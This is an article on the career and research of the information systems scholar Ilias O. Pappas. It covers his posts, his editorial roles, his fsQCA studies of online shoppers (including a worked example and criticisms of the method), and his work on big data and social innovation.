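# Ilias O. Pappas: career and research in information systems

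## Education, academic posts and editorial roles

Ilias O. Pappas is an information systems scholar who holds professorships at two Norwegian universities, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim and the University of Agder (UiA) in Kristiansand. He earned his doctorate at the Ionian University in Corfu, Greece, and joined NTNU as a research fellow in 2016. He first studied the emotions and motives of online shoppers, then how organisations and societies can use large datasets, and later the responsible use of artificial intelligence, especially in public services. He has published more than 150 articles in journals and conference proceedings, according to his NTNU staff page. He wrote most of them with co-authors.

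Information systems (IS) is the academic field that studies how people and organisations adopt and use information technology, and how it changes them. A computer scientist might try to make a shop's recommendation engine more accurate, while an IS researcher is more likely to ask why some customers buy what it recommends and others feel spied on, or whether the shop earns anything from it. Much of the field developed around tools for managers, and Ionian University's *Information Systems and Databases Laboratory*, in the department where Pappas trained, still lists management information systems, strategic decision making, business intelligence and decision support among its subjects. Data science and AI have since become more central. Pappas (2022), in *[tenured] Associate Professor in Information Systems @ UiA/Norway*, advertised a permanent post for someone to apply either to "organizational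 and societal problems", and asked for expertise in quantitative methods.

Universities place information systems in different faculties. Agder's information systems department is in the Faculty of Social Sciences. At NTNU, Pappas works in the Department of Computer Science, which is part of a faculty of information technology and electrical engineering.

### The doctorate in Corfu

The Greek national archive of doctoral theses, reproduced in OpenArchives.gr's *Department of Informatics*, lists his thesis under 2015. He wrote it in English and titled it *Personalized e-commerce services: the role of emotions on customer behavior*. Patrick Mikalef, who became one of his most frequent co-authors, received his doctorate from the same department that year with a thesis on how information technology contributes to firms' competitive advantage. According to *Ilias Pappas*, a profile on the researchers'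 résumé site Impactio, Pappas studied at the Ionian University from 2011 to 2015 and worked there as a research assistant from June 2011.

The archive's listing does not name a supervisor. Two members of the department, Panos Kourouthanassis and Vassilios Chrissikopoulos, co-wrote his main articles on personalised online shopping, and ISDLAB, the department's information systems laboratory, still lists Kourouthanassis as permanent staff. Either could have supervised the thesis, but co-authorship alone does not prove it. His university biographies list no degrees before the doctorate, and his education record on Impactio starts with the doctoral years.

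### From fellowships to two professorships

Impactio is also the source for the order of his Norwegian posts:

- February 2016: ERCIM fellow at NTNU
- February 2017: postdoctoral researcher at NTNU
- February 2018: Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellow at NTNU
- January 2019: associate professor at UiA

These are start dates only. Impactio lists every post as current, including the 2011 research assistantship, so its entries don't show when any post ended.

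ERCIM is the European Research Consortium for Informatics and Mathematics, whose "Alain Bensoussan" fellowships support researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. *User Experience in Personalized E-Commerce* (2016), a conference paper by Pappas, Mikalef and Giannakos, fits the 2016 date because all three gave NTNU as their address. Pappas kept his tie to Corfu after the move. *Sense and sensibility in personalized e-commerce* (2017), another study of online shoppers, written with Kourouthanassis and other colleagues, lists him at both NTNU and the Ionian University. Impactio is the only source for the postdoctoral post of February 2017.

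There is better evidence for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union grant to an individual researcher. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, published on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, covers 1 February 2018 to 31 January 2020. Pappas did fieldwork in Nepal for the project, INITIATE, which concerned big data and social innovation. The start date matches Impactio's, but by the end date Pappas had been an associate professor at Agder for about a year. The CORDIS report does not mention the Agder post, and neither university's biography explains how he combined the two. A part-time arrangement would account for the overlap, though that is a guess.

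Pappas worked on larger projects at the University of Agder. His profile there, last changed on 2 January 2024, lists an internal grant of 200,000 kroner for a learning analytics project (2019–2021) and one million kroner from the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) for a study of its chatbot (2020–2021). The Research Council of Norway gave 20 million kroner to AI4Users (2020–2024), a project on making AI in public services understandable to non-experts. Two European projects began in 2023: AGORA, a doctoral training programme on the metaverse with a budget of €4 million, and FAME, which is building a marketplace for financial data with €16 million. These amounts are totals for whole projects, several of which have many partners, and the profile does not specify which part Pappas led or how much his group received.

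The same profile, from January 2024, is the earliest dated evidence that he was a full professor, and it lists him at that rank at both universities. Neither university gives a date for the promotions. Inforte's *Pappas, Ilias*, an undated speaker's biography from a Finnish seminar programme for researchers, also lists him as professor at both universities and as leader of Agder's Human-Centred AI group. It is probably older than the profile, because it gives his article count as "over 100" rather than over 150. The promotions therefore took place between January 2019 and the start of 2024, more likely in the later part of that period.

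It is harder to tell which of his two chairs is the main one. *Ilias O. Pappas*, his profile on Frontiers' research network Loop, lists Agder as his primary affiliation and NTNU second. But it still lists him as an associate professor, so it describes an earlier arrangement. The computer science bibliography dblp's *Ilias O. Pappas* lists NTNU first. *Ilias Pappas*, his current staff profile at the University of Agder, lists him as a full professor there and "also" a full professor at NTNU, while his NTNU profile lists the NTNU post first. He has an office in each city. His NTNU biography includes several recent appointments that Agder's lacks, which may mean that Trondheim is now his main base, or only that he updates one page more often than the other.

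He has been involved in doctoral training at both universities, presumably as a supervisor. NTNU's publication list includes his name on Tumaini Kabudi's 2023 thesis at Agder, about learning systems that use AI to adapt to the student, and on Leif Erik Opland's 2024 thesis at NTNU, about digital innovation that starts with ordinary employees.

### Work for journals

The table lists the journal roles in Pappas's current NTNU biography and describes the work each involves. Scholars do this work alongside their university jobs. The descriptions are general because each journal divides the work a little differently.

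| Role | Journals | What the work usually involves |
|---|---|---|
| Co-editor (current) | *Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems* | Shares responsibility for the whole journal, including its direction and final decisions on articles |
| Executive editor (current) | *Information Systems Frontiers* | Holds a senior place in running the journal; the duties vary more than for the other titles |
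| Associate editor (current) | *International Journal of Information Management*; *Journal of Business Research*; *Communications of the AIS*; *Behaviour & Information Technology*; *Journal of Information Technology Case and Application Research* | Takes charge of single manuscripts: finds reviewers, weighs their reports and recommends a decision |
| Editorial review board member (current) | *Information Systems Research* | Reviews manuscripts regularly, but does not decide on them |
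| Senior editor (past) | *International Journal of Information Management Data Insights* | Oversees associate editors and often makes the decision on a manuscript |
| Guest editor (one issue or section at a time) | *Information & Management*; *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*; *Information Systems Frontiers*; *Information Technology & People*; *Information Systems and e-Business Management* | Proposes a theme, invites submissions, manages their review and writes an introduction |

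The co-editorship carries the most responsibility of Pappas's current roles. His seat on the board of *Information Systems Research* carries much less, but an invitation to review regularly for one of the field's most selective journals is a sign of professional standing.

Pappas's NTNU and Agder biographies differ on his role at *International Journal of Information Management Data Insights*. The NTNU biography lists him as a former senior editor who served from the journal's founding, while the Agder biography lists him as a current associate editor. The NTNU biography is newer, so he no longer serves, but his rank remains unclear. He may have held both positions in turn, or one of the biographies may be loosely worded.

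The University of Agder profile of January 2024 adds the *International Journal of Electronic Commerce* and the *International Journal of Information Management* to NTNU's list of journals for which Pappas has been a guest editor, and his publications confirm both. In 2021, Pappas, Mikalef and three others introduced a special section on AI and business value in the *International Journal of Information Management*. In 2024, he, Roberta Cuel, Federica Ceci and P. K. Senyo wrote an editorial on digital platforms for the *International Journal of Electronic Commerce*. He also co-wrote a 2023 editorial on the sharing economy for *Industrial Marketing Management*, which none of his university biographies mentions.

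Guest editors choose their themes, so these issues are a fair guide to what Pappas and his collaborators thought the field should discuss. Two of the editorials in *Information Systems Frontiers* concern responsible AI and responsible digital transformation, and he was publishing research on these subjects at the same time. Much of that research has appeared in journals he helps to edit. *Behaviour & Information Technology* published his review of human-centred AI, written with Stefan Schmager and Polyxeni Vassilakopoulou, in 2025, and the *Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems* published articles by him in 2025 and 2026. Academic editors often publish in their own journals, which normally have a colleague handle those submissions.

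### Conferences and learned societies

Pappas has chaired tracks on AI and on big data analytics at the European, Americas and Mediterranean conferences on information systems, and on information management at the IEEE Conference on Business Informatics. In information systems, as in computer science, conferences publish full reviewed papers, and organising them is a serious part of academic service. A track chair's role is roughly that of an associate editor at a journal, but it covers one conference theme and involves handling dozens of papers at once to a fixed deadline.

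His longest commitment is to Working Group 6.11 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), an umbrella body for computing societies around the world. The group, titled "Communication Aspects of the E-World", runs an annual conference, I3E, on e-business, e-services and e-society. Pappas has held three offices in the group. Impactio lists him as secretary, when he was still an associate professor. Agder's January 2024 profile lists him as vice-chair, and NTNU now lists him as chair.

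Agder's current staff profile still lists him as "vice-chair", presumably because nobody has revised the paragraph, which repeats the wording of 2024. The Norwegian-language version of NTNU's *Ilias Pappas* page lists him as chair and includes publications into 2025, but omits *Information Systems Research*, the Scandinavian co-editorship and his newest society roles. He therefore probably became chair some time after January 2024 and added the other appointments to his biography later. The biographies give no start dates for these appointments.

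In September 2019 Pappas was general chair of I3E, which NTNU hosted in Trondheim. He was then both a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellow and an associate professor at Agder. He also co-edited the proceedings of the accompanying workshops, on digital transformation for a sustainable society, with colleagues including Mikalef, Letizia Jaccheri and John Krogstie. dblp lists him as a co-editor of the I3E proceedings every year from 2019 to 2025, as the conference moved from Norway to South Africa, Ireland, England, Brazil, the Netherlands and Cyprus. Yogesh Dwivedi and Matti Mäntymäki edited the volumes with him from 2019 to 2024, and both also co-wrote several of his editorials for journal special issues.

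He also holds office in the Association for Information Systems (AIS), the field's main international society and the publisher of *Communications of the AIS*. He is vice-president of its special interest group on artificial intelligence, SIGAI. The association has named him a Distinguished Member at the "Cum Laude" level. NTNU gives no year for either, and Agder's biography omits both.

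## Combinations of causes in online behaviour

Online shops can use customer records to choose which products and offers each person sees. Some people buy more when shops do this, while others find it intrusive. Pappas studied this difference in his doctoral research and for several years afterwards, with Panos Kourouthanassis and Vassilios Chrissikopoulos in Corfu and Michail Giannakos at NTNU. Customers who want better recommendations have to share personal data and give up some privacy, a trade-off that marketing scholars call the personalisation-privacy paradox. The group thought that earlier work had paid too little attention to how customers feel.

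### Emotions between personalisation and buying

For *Assessing Emotions Related to Privacy and Trust in Personalized Services*, Pappas, Giannakos and colleagues (2013) surveyed 182 Greek online shoppers in June and July 2012. The shoppers used seven-point scales to rate their trust in online sellers, their privacy concerns, their happiness and anxiety when using personalised services, and their intention to buy. The researchers analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, a statistical technique that estimates several linked relationships at once. Shoppers who trusted online sellers more tended to be happier using personalised services, and those with greater privacy concerns tended to be more anxious. Happiness had a very strong positive link with the intention to buy (a path coefficient of 0.90), while anxiety had a weak negative link (−0.14).

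In *Shiny happy people buying*, Pappas, Kourouthanassis and colleagues (2014) added personalisation to the model, again with 182 shoppers. They found that personalisation evoked positive emotions, which in turn increased the intention to buy. Negative emotions lowered that intention, but personalisation did not provoke them.

A single questionnaire is weak evidence for such a causal chain because it measures every step at once. Shoppers may be happier with a site's recommendations because they already plan to buy from it.

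### One survey, several papers

In 2016 Pappas and Giannakos returned to the subject in a conference paper with Patrick Mikalef. This time they used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA), which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. The sample was again 182 customers, and among those with high purchase intentions they found five such combinations, or configurations, of trust, privacy concerns, emotions and experience.

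The data are almost certainly those of 2012. The 2013 and 2016 papers have the same split of men and women, and the same averages and standard deviations for privacy concerns, happiness and anxiety, to two decimal places. Average trust differs slightly (3.05 and 3.18), perhaps because different questions were used to measure it. According to the 2013 paper, 182 of about 600 people approached responded, but according to the 2016 paper, 215 responded, of whom 182 had used personalised shopping. The 2014 study probably used the same survey, though the main evidence is the matching sample size.

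*User experience in personalized online shopping* (Pappas, 2018), a single-author article in the *European Journal of Marketing*, has the same correlation table and the same five configurations as the 2016 paper. The article gives no date for the survey. If the data are from 2012, its advice to retailers is based on answers that were six years old at publication.

These papers therefore analyse the same people in different ways, so their agreement is not replication. Some support comes from a larger sample of 582 experienced customers, which Pappas and colleagues used for their 2017 study of persuasion. They found that positive emotions strengthened the effect of persuasion on purchase intentions, while negative emotions did not. *Explaining online shopping behavior with fsQCA* (Pappas, Kourouthanassis and colleagues, 2016) also used a sample of 582 shoppers, so the researchers seem to have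 analysed that survey in both ways as well.

### Woodside's case against net effects

The change of method owed much to Arch Woodside, a marketing scholar and long-time editor of the *Journal of Business Research*, who objected to his field's reliance on regression and related techniques. Regression estimates a net effect, which is how much the outcome changes on average when one factor changes and the others stay the same. Woodside argued that this average may describe few of the people in a dataset. Even when trust and buying rise together overall, some customers trust a shop and buy nothing, and others buy without trusting it. He called such exceptions contrarian cases and wanted researchers to explain them.

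Equifinality means that different combinations of causes can lead to the same outcome. Causal asymmetry means that the reasons for an outcome need not be the reverse of the reasons for its absence. For example, if happy customers buy because a shop gives them good offers, customers who stay away are not necessarily unhappy.

Trust and purchase intention correlate at only 0.41 in the shopping data, so the data could include many contrarian cases. But Pappas and his co-authors overstated the contrast when they wrote that regression-based models require a predictor to be both necessary and sufficient, since a regression slope implies neither. Regression can also handle combinations through interaction terms, although these become hard to interpret with three or four factors. Woodside's argument is strongest against studies that report average effects without examining the people who don't fit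 them.

### How fsQCA works

The sociologist Charles Ragin developed fsQCA from an older method for comparing cases such as countries. fsQCA treats each factor as a set that a case can partly belong to. The variable "trust", for example, becomes the set "customers with high trust".

The first step, calibration, converts raw answers into memberships between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses the answers that correspond to full membership (0.95), the crossover point (0.5) and full non-membership (0.05). On the seven-point scale, Pappas set these at 6, 4 and 2, and a logistic curve filled in the values between them. A customer whose trust averages 5 gets a membership of about 0.82 on this curve, whereas the linear conversion described in the 2016 paper would give about 0.73. Membership in the opposite condition is 1 minus the original membership, and a customer's membership in a combination is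 the lowest of their memberships in its parts.

Next, the software builds a truth table with one row for every possible combination of conditions. The shopping study had seven conditions (trust, privacy concerns, four emotions and experience), so its table had 2⁷ = 128 rows. Each customer belongs mainly to one row. Pappas dropped rows with fewer than three customers, so with a sample of 182, at most 60 of the 128 rows could remain. The researcher then keeps the rows whose members consistently show the outcome.

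Two measures do most of the work from here. With x as a case's membership in a combination and y as its membership in the outcome:

- Consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ x
- Coverage = Σ min(x, y) / Σ y

Consistency measures how reliably cases with the combination also show the outcome. Coverage measures how much of the outcome the combination accounts for. In an example with five invented customers, x is each customer's membership in "trusting and happy" and y is their membership in "high intention to buy".

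| Customer | x | y | min(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Consistency is 2.6 / 2.8 = 0.93, and coverage is 2.6 / 3.2 = 0.81. Customers A and D lower the consistency a little, because their membership in the combination exceeds their intention to buy. Customer E intends to buy without being especially trusting or happy. This lowers the coverage, since something else must explain E's intention, but it doesn't lower the consistency.

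The last step is logical reduction. If trusting, happy customers have high intentions whether or not they are experienced, experience is redundant and the software removes it. Rows with too few cases can be treated in three ways. The complex solution makes no assumptions about them, the parsimonious solution uses whatever assumptions give the shortest answer, and the intermediate solution allows only assumptions that fit existing theory. Conditions in the parsimonious solution are called core, and those that appear only in the intermediate solution are called peripheral. A core condition therefore has stronger support in the analysis, but its status depends partly on combinations that nobody observed.

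### What the shoppers' answers showed

The table lists the five configurations for high purchase intention in the 2016 and 2018 papers. "Privacy" means concern about privacy. A condition missing from a row made no difference in that configuration.

| | Customers with high purchase intention | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High trust and happiness; low anxiety, sadness and anger | 0.97 | 0.42 |
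| 2 | High privacy concerns and happiness; low anxiety, sadness and anger | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 3 | High experience; low trust and privacy concerns; low anxiety, sadness and anger | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | High trust, privacy concerns and happiness; low experience, sadness and anger | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 5 | High trust, privacy concerns, happiness and experience, with high anxiety, sadness and anger | 0.92 | 0.18 |

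Four of the five configurations include happiness. In the third, which does not, experienced customers may buy from a seller they do not much trust, provided that nothing has upset them. The configurations overlap, so their individual coverage figures add up to more than the 0.70 for all five together. These figures are shares of the total membership in the outcome, although Pappas sometimes incorrectly describes them as shares of customers.

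The 2018 article added an analysis of low or medium purchase intention, which produced six configurations. The largest (coverage 0.51) consisted of inexperienced, unhappy customers. In another, customers trusted the seller but were worried about privacy and unhappy with the service. Low trust appeared in three of the six, each time with a negative emotion. The six are not simply the first five reversed, which is consistent with causal asymmetry.

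Pappas also tested whether any single condition was necessary. None reached the usual consistency threshold of 0.9, so he concluded that customers can have high intentions without any one of the factors. He wrote that no condition was sufficient alone either, but his own figures make that doubtful. A necessary condition has to be present wherever the outcome is, so the formulas for consistency and coverage swap in this test. His necessity table therefore also shows how happiness performs as a sufficient condition, with a consistency of 0.87 and a coverage of 0.78. All five configurations together have a consistency of 0.91 and a coverage of 0.70, so happiness alone is nearly as consistent and has higher coverage. The simpler statistics of 2013 had already identified happiness as the main factor, and fsQCA mostly added detail about smaller groups.

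In 2018, Pappas also counted the customers who fit each prediction. Of 11 customers with high trust, happiness and experience, 9 had high purchase intentions, as did 7 of 8 with high trust and happiness but less experience. Of 32 with low trust and happiness and high privacy concerns, 26 had low or medium intentions. A fourth prediction, about distrustful customers with negative emotions, held for only 11 of 20. Pappas called the predictions partially supported, which overstates the support for the last one. The counts are useful because they show how few people some of the combinations describe.

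Finally, he split the sample at random, found configurations in one part and tested them on the other. The first configuration for high intention had a consistency of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.33 in the second part. This is good evidence that the pattern was not a fluke produced by a few respondents, but both parts came from the same survey, whose respondents were recruited by word of mouth.

### The 2021 guidelines

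Pappas and Woodside described the method in *Fuzzy-set Qualitative Comparative Analysis (fsQCA)* (2021), a practical guide in the *International Journal of Information Management* for researchers in information systems and marketing who know regression but not set theory. *Configurational theory*, an introduction to the wider approach that is hosted by Newcastle University, cites the guide for the difference between sets, such as "Swedish", and variables, such as "nationality".

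Before running fsQCA, the guide recommends that researchers divide each variable into bands, cross-tabulate them and look for contrarian cases. If there are many, an analysis of combinations is likely to be useful. Researchers should then explain their calibration anchors. For a seven-point scale, 6, 4 and 2 are a reasonable choice, but skewed answers may need anchors based on percentiles. A case with a score of exactly 0.5 belongs to no row of the truth table, and adding a tiny constant to the score solves this problem.

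For the truth table, Pappas and Woodside recommend setting a minimum number of cases per row that keeps at least 80% of the sample, and checking a second consistency measure, proportional reduction in inconsistency (PRI). With fuzzy sets, a combination can appear consistent with both an outcome and its opposite, and PRI removes this overlap. In the example of five customers, PRI is 0.89, slightly below the ordinary consistency of 0.93. A value below 0.5 indicates a serious problem. Pappas and Woodside keep the split-sample test from Pappas's 2018 article but add PRI, which that article did not report.

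### Objections and replies

Chris Krogslund, Danny Choi and Mathias Poertner made two of the main criticisms in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* (2015). They reanalysed three published fsQCA studies and found that small changes in the researcher's settings, including the calibration, could change which combinations counted as sufficient. In simulations, they also found that the method often included randomly generated variables in its "sufficient" combinations. A study with 128 possible combinations and 182 people has many opportunities for such chance findings.

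Defenders reply that calibration should never be arbitrary. *Getting calibration right* (2025), advice published by the QCA research network COMPASSS, treats a membership score as the degree to which a statement is true. A household belongs to the set of poor households because it cannot make ends meet, however far its income is from some point on a scale. This is a good answer for researchers who know their cases well, but it helps less with questionnaires, where a 6 for trust has no such outside meaning and the researcher has never met the respondents.

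The choice of calibration anchors matters in the shopping study. Average trust was 3.18 and average concern about privacy was 5.35, so with a crossover of 4 the typical customer counts as distrustful and worried. Anchors based on the sample's own distribution would have sorted many people differently. The papers also give no separate anchors for experience, which was measured as a number of purchases (13.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 29.3) rather than on a seven-point scale. The same five configurations appeared in 2016, with a consistency threshold of 0.85, and in 2018, with a threshold of 0.75, which is one sign of stability. But Pappas did not report how moving the calibration anchors affected the results.

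Nikou, Mezei and colleagues (2022), in *FsQCA in entrepreneurship research*, found inconsistent practice in the studies they reviewed and recommended testing how far results depend on the thresholds. Greckhamer, Furnari and colleagues (2018) took a similar position on strategy and organisation research. They responded to the management scholar Danny Miller's concerns about QCA by agreeing with his advice and setting out good practice for each stage from sampling to interpretation. Such checks deal with much of the first criticism. The split-sample test in the guidelines also offers some protection against chance combinations, since a random pattern should usually fail in the second half of the data.

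The causal objection is harder to answer. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective* (2014), Samuel Lucas and Alisa Szatrowski tested QCA on data whose causes they already knew and reported that it often failed to find them. Ragin and other defenders replied that Lucas and Szatrowski had applied the method mechanically and broken its rules. Even if the defenders are right, a correct fsQCA of survey answers finds only associations. An unmeasured factor, such as a cheerful temperament, could raise both happiness and the intention to buy, and would do so in both halves of a split sample. Pappas acknowledged that his data were self-reported and came from a snowball sample, in which respondents recruit others, and suggested adding interviews and records of actual purchases. Without those, his configurations are better read as descriptions of types of customer than as "causal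 recipes", the method's term for them.

### From shops to computer science students

The collaborators soon used fsQCA well beyond shopping. *Καθηγητής Παναγιώτης Κουρουθανάσης*, Kourouthanassis's page at the Corfu laboratory ISDLab, lists joint papers with Pappas on e-government, mobile games, social media and travellers' searches for information.

Pappas and Giannakos applied the method to education. In *Assessing Student Behavior in Computer Science Education with an fsQCA Approach* (2017), written with Letizia Jaccheri and Demetrios Sampson, they examined why students intend to continue a computer science degree. They surveyed 344 students about what they gained from their studies, the barriers they faced, their motivation and their performance, and found eight configurations associated with a high intention to continue. The approach suits this problem because a department may need to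 help a struggling but motivated student differently from a capable one who is losing interest. But the study again measured stated intention, and it did not follow the students to see who stayed.

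## Big data, social innovation and digital transformation

Pappas began to study organisations while he was still publishing on shoppers and students. In 2016 he co-wrote a conference paper on big data and strategy with Patrick Mikalef, Giannakos, John Krogstie and George Lekakos, and NTNU lists it among his first publications in Trondheim. He had previously studied how people react when a shop uses their data, and he now began to examine what a firm, and later a whole society, could gain from such data.

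Mikalef was the first author of most of the joint work on firms. According to NTNU's *Patrick Mikalef*, he took his first degree and his doctorate in Corfu, with a master's degree in Utrecht in between. He is now a professor in the same NTNU department as Pappas. He too held a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, for a project called CADENT, "Competitive Advantage for the Data-driven Enterprise". CADENT involved direct collaboration with INITIATE, Pappas's fellowship project.

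### What a company needs besides data

In *Big data analytics capabilities*, a literature review published online in 2017, Mikalef, Pappas and colleagues tried to explain how companies profit from large datasets. They found 459 papers and reports from 2010 onwards and kept 84 after checking titles, abstracts and quality. They left out work on public administration because they were interested in business value.

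The review distinguishes three terms that other researchers often use interchangeably. Big data means datasets that are unusually large, varied and fast-changing. Big data analytics also covers the tools and techniques for analysing them. A big data analytics capability is an organisation's ability to gather and combine data, technology and skills so that analysis informs its decisions. This ability can differ greatly between firms that buy the same software.

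The reasoning comes from the resource-based view, the theory in strategic management that a firm gains a lasting advantage from resources that are valuable, rare, and hard to imitate or replace. Software that anyone can buy does not meet that standard, but a firm's way of combining it with people and habits might. Mikalef and colleagues sorted the necessary resources into the types below.

| Type | Resources | What they contribute |
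|---|---|---|
| Tangible | Data, infrastructure, software | Accurate and timely data that analysts from different departments can combine |
| Intangible | Governance, data-driven culture | Rules on who decides what, and managers who act on results |
| Human | Technical, business, relational and analytical knowledge | Staff who can build models, choose useful problems and explain the answers |

Executives often said that infrastructure was not a major problem. A harder problem was that many companies ran big data projects but still relied on managers' experience or intuition.

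The review also uses the idea of dynamic capabilities, which are a firm's abilities to change how it works when its market changes. Operational capabilities are its abilities to run its present business. For example, a supermarket's analysts might notice that young families are moving to home delivery. Filling orders efficiently is an operational capability, while shifting staff and warehouses towards delivery before competitors do is a dynamic one. Without at least one of these capabilities, the supermarket would gain little from the analysts' discovery.

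Mikalef and colleagues concluded that the value of big data comes from the organisational capabilities it strengthens, not from technology alone. They acknowledged that little research supported this. Most evidence on performance was anecdotal, and researchers had listed the components of an analytics capability without finding out how firms combine them. Mikalef and colleagues also asked why insights often fail to lead to action, and how to measure value without being biased by enthusiasm for the technology.

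Some of the definitions they collected also treat good performance as part of the capability. One describes the capability as a firm's ability to set the best price and identify profitable customers. A firm that fits this description is already doing well, so a link between capability and performance would be partly true by definition. The review's own approach, which starts from resources, mostly avoids this problem.

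### Testing the link to performance

In 2019 Mikalef, Krogstie, Pappas and Paul Pavlou published an article in *Information & Management* on the relationship between big data analytics capability and competitive performance. NTNU lists its subtitle as "The mediating roles of dynamic and operational capabilities". A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. For example, analytics might raise a supermarket's profits by helping it reorganise its deliveries. If analytics improved performance only through such steps, findings that changed nothing in the company would bring no competitive gain.

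Researchers in this field usually measure each link in such a chain by asking managers. Mikalef and Krogstie (2018), in *Big Data Analytics as an Enabler of Process Innovation Capabilities*, a related study without Pappas, surveyed Norway's 500 largest companies by revenue. They telephoned each company to find a suitable respondent, such as the chief information officer, and received 202 complete responses in 2017. Respondents used seven-point scales to rate their firm's data, technology, skills and culture, and its ability to improve or replace its processes. Using fsQCA, Mikalef and Krogstie found that the importance of each resource varied with the firm's circumstances, and that several combinations were associated with strong process innovation.

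About 40% of the companies responded, which is good for a survey of senior managers. Mikalef and Krogstie also compared early with late respondents and found no significant differences. But, like the shopping questionnaires, their survey measured the supposed cause and effect together. An optimistic manager could raise both scores, and their statistical test would detect severe bias of this kind but could miss moderate bias. Company accounts, patents or repeated surveys would be better evidence.

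### The Digital Transformation and Sustainability model

In 2018 Pappas, Mikalef, Giannakos, Krogstie and Lekakos extended the idea from firms to society with the Digital Transformation and Sustainability (DTS) model. They presented it in their introduction to a journal special issue that also contained the literature review. Digital transformation here means changes that digital technology brings about in how an organisation or society works.

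The model starts with five groups of "data actors" who generate and use data: universities, private companies, public bodies, civil society, and individuals such as entrepreneurs. The first four come from the "quadruple helix", an existing theory of innovation. Pappas and his co-authors counted individual entrepreneurs separately because they considered this group especially important for creativity and social impact.

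Each actor needs an analytics capability suited to its own situation. The components are much the same as in the literature review: basic resources and technology, technical and managerial skills, a data-driven culture and organisational learning. Actors use the capability to create value and bring about business and social change, then learn from the results and improve the capability. Over time, and with enough cooperation between the actors, this cycle is supposed to lead to digital transformation and a sustainable society.

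One of their examples is a company that offers its employees free fitness trackers if they agree to meet activity goals. In the example, the employees become healthier, the company becomes more productive, the government spends less on medical care and researchers get data. But employees might worry about their employer knowing how well they sleep, or feel unable to refuse the offer, and the model has no obvious way to account for such conflicts of interest.

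The five did discuss privacy. Writing while the Cambridge Analytica scandal was in the news, in which a political marketing firm obtained personal data from Facebook, they said that regulation alone had not solved such problems. They also acknowledged that the social value of big data was still unclear. The model is weakest where it moves from firms to society. The literature review had deliberately excluded public administration, and a government or charity cannot measure success by its advantage over competitors. The DTS model is best read as a list of who and what to study, since nobody had yet tested it as a whole.

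### INITIATE and the fieldwork in Nepal

INITIATE was meant to supply some of the missing evidence on society. In a 2017 position paper with Mikalef and Giannakos, Pappas and Jaccheri had already called for a framework of best practices for using big data in social innovation, or new ways of meeting social needs. Social entrepreneurs start ventures for that purpose. The project's stated objective on CORDIS repeats much of the position paper. The planned outputs were literature reviews, empirical studies, a tested framework and prototype applications that would show what big data could do for society.

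According to the final report in CORDIS's *INnovation through bIg daTa and socIal enTreprEneurship*, the project began with the reviews. It also ran a course at NTNU in which students designed digital solutions to social problems. Pappas travelled to Nepal as well, although the original plan did not include a developing country. He held interviews and focus groups with 26 participants there and observed the social innovation projects they worked on.

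He analysed the material using the concept of affordances, which are possibilities for action that a technology offers to a particular user in a particular setting. For example, a satellite map offers the possibility of flood planning to an engineer who can read it and has the authority to act, but not to a villager who never sees it. People have to perceive an affordance before they can actualise it, or put it to use. In *Big Data Analytics Affordances for Social innovation* (2021), Pappas and Devinder Thapa, a colleague at Agder, proposed a framework for both steps.

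The project identified five affordances of big data analytics:

- predictability
- mappability
- assessability
- discernability
- researchability

CORDIS gives the economic status of citizens as an example of discernability. If analysts can tell who is poor and where they live, a government can direct help to them. The names of the other affordances presumably refer to forecasting events, locating them, judging conditions or results, and investigating new questions. These affordances overlap, since a poverty map also helps officials assess need, so another researcher might have identified four or six in the same interviews.

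Institutions such as government agencies, banks and markets partly determine whether people can use an affordance. Pappas and Thapa call helpful ones institutional supports and missing or weak ones institutional voids. Voids can hinder social innovation, but the Nepal study found that they can also prompt it. A lack of money at home led innovators to approach international funding agencies, which created new international networks. The project also reported "traces of societal change" in education, the environment and socioeconomic development.

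Interviews and observation suit this kind of question because they can show how people understood a technology, what obstacles they faced and how they got round them, none of which a seven-point scale would capture well. A single well-documented workaround is also enough to refute the idea that institutional voids always hinder innovation.

But interviews with 26 people cannot show how often this happens. The participants were active in social innovation projects, so the study was more likely to find people who had overcome an obstacle than people who had given up. The study also cannot show that analytics caused the social changes, because it did not compare these projects with similar ones that did not use analytics. CORDIS describes the framework as "tested empirically", which is too strong. The fieldwork illustrated and refined the framework, but testing it would require new cases, preferably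 including failed projects and other countries.

The final report is more convincing on academic output than on social effects. It lists citations, talks and thousands of reads on ResearchGate, a networking site for academics, as evidence of impact. According to the report, policymakers had seen the findings, but it doesn't mention any government changing a policy because of them.

### Responsible transformation

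The 2019 I3E conference in Trondheim was titled "Digital Transformation for a Sustainable Society in the 21st Century". In 2023, five of the six editors of its proceedings (Pappas, Mikalef, Yogesh Dwivedi, Letizia Jaccheri and Krogstie) published an editorial in *Information Systems Frontiers* called "Responsible Digital Transformation for a Sustainable Society". The conference proceedings that NTNU lists for 2020 and 2021 already had "Responsible" in their titles, applied to information technology in 2020 and to AI and analytics in 2021.

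Adding "responsible" corrects an imbalance in the DTS model. In 2018, Pappas and his co-authors treated the lack of agreed rules on data mainly as a barrier to adopting big data, so rules were useful because they helped transformation go ahead. If transformation has to be responsible, some projects should not go ahead, however much value they create, and somebody must answer for any harm caused by those that do. In the fitness tracker example, an employer would have to ask whether staff could freely refuse before it counted the savings.

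### Innovation by employees

Pappas returned to people inside organisations in his work with Leif Erik Opland on employee-driven digital innovation. This kind of innovation begins with staff whose jobs do not normally include it, such as a caseworker who thinks of a better online form. Pappas and Opland wrote their first plan for studying it in public organisations in 2020, with Jaccheri and Jostein Engesmo. The plan, which CORDIS lists among INITIATE's publications, was to use action design research, in which researchers help an organisation to build something and study what happens as they do so.

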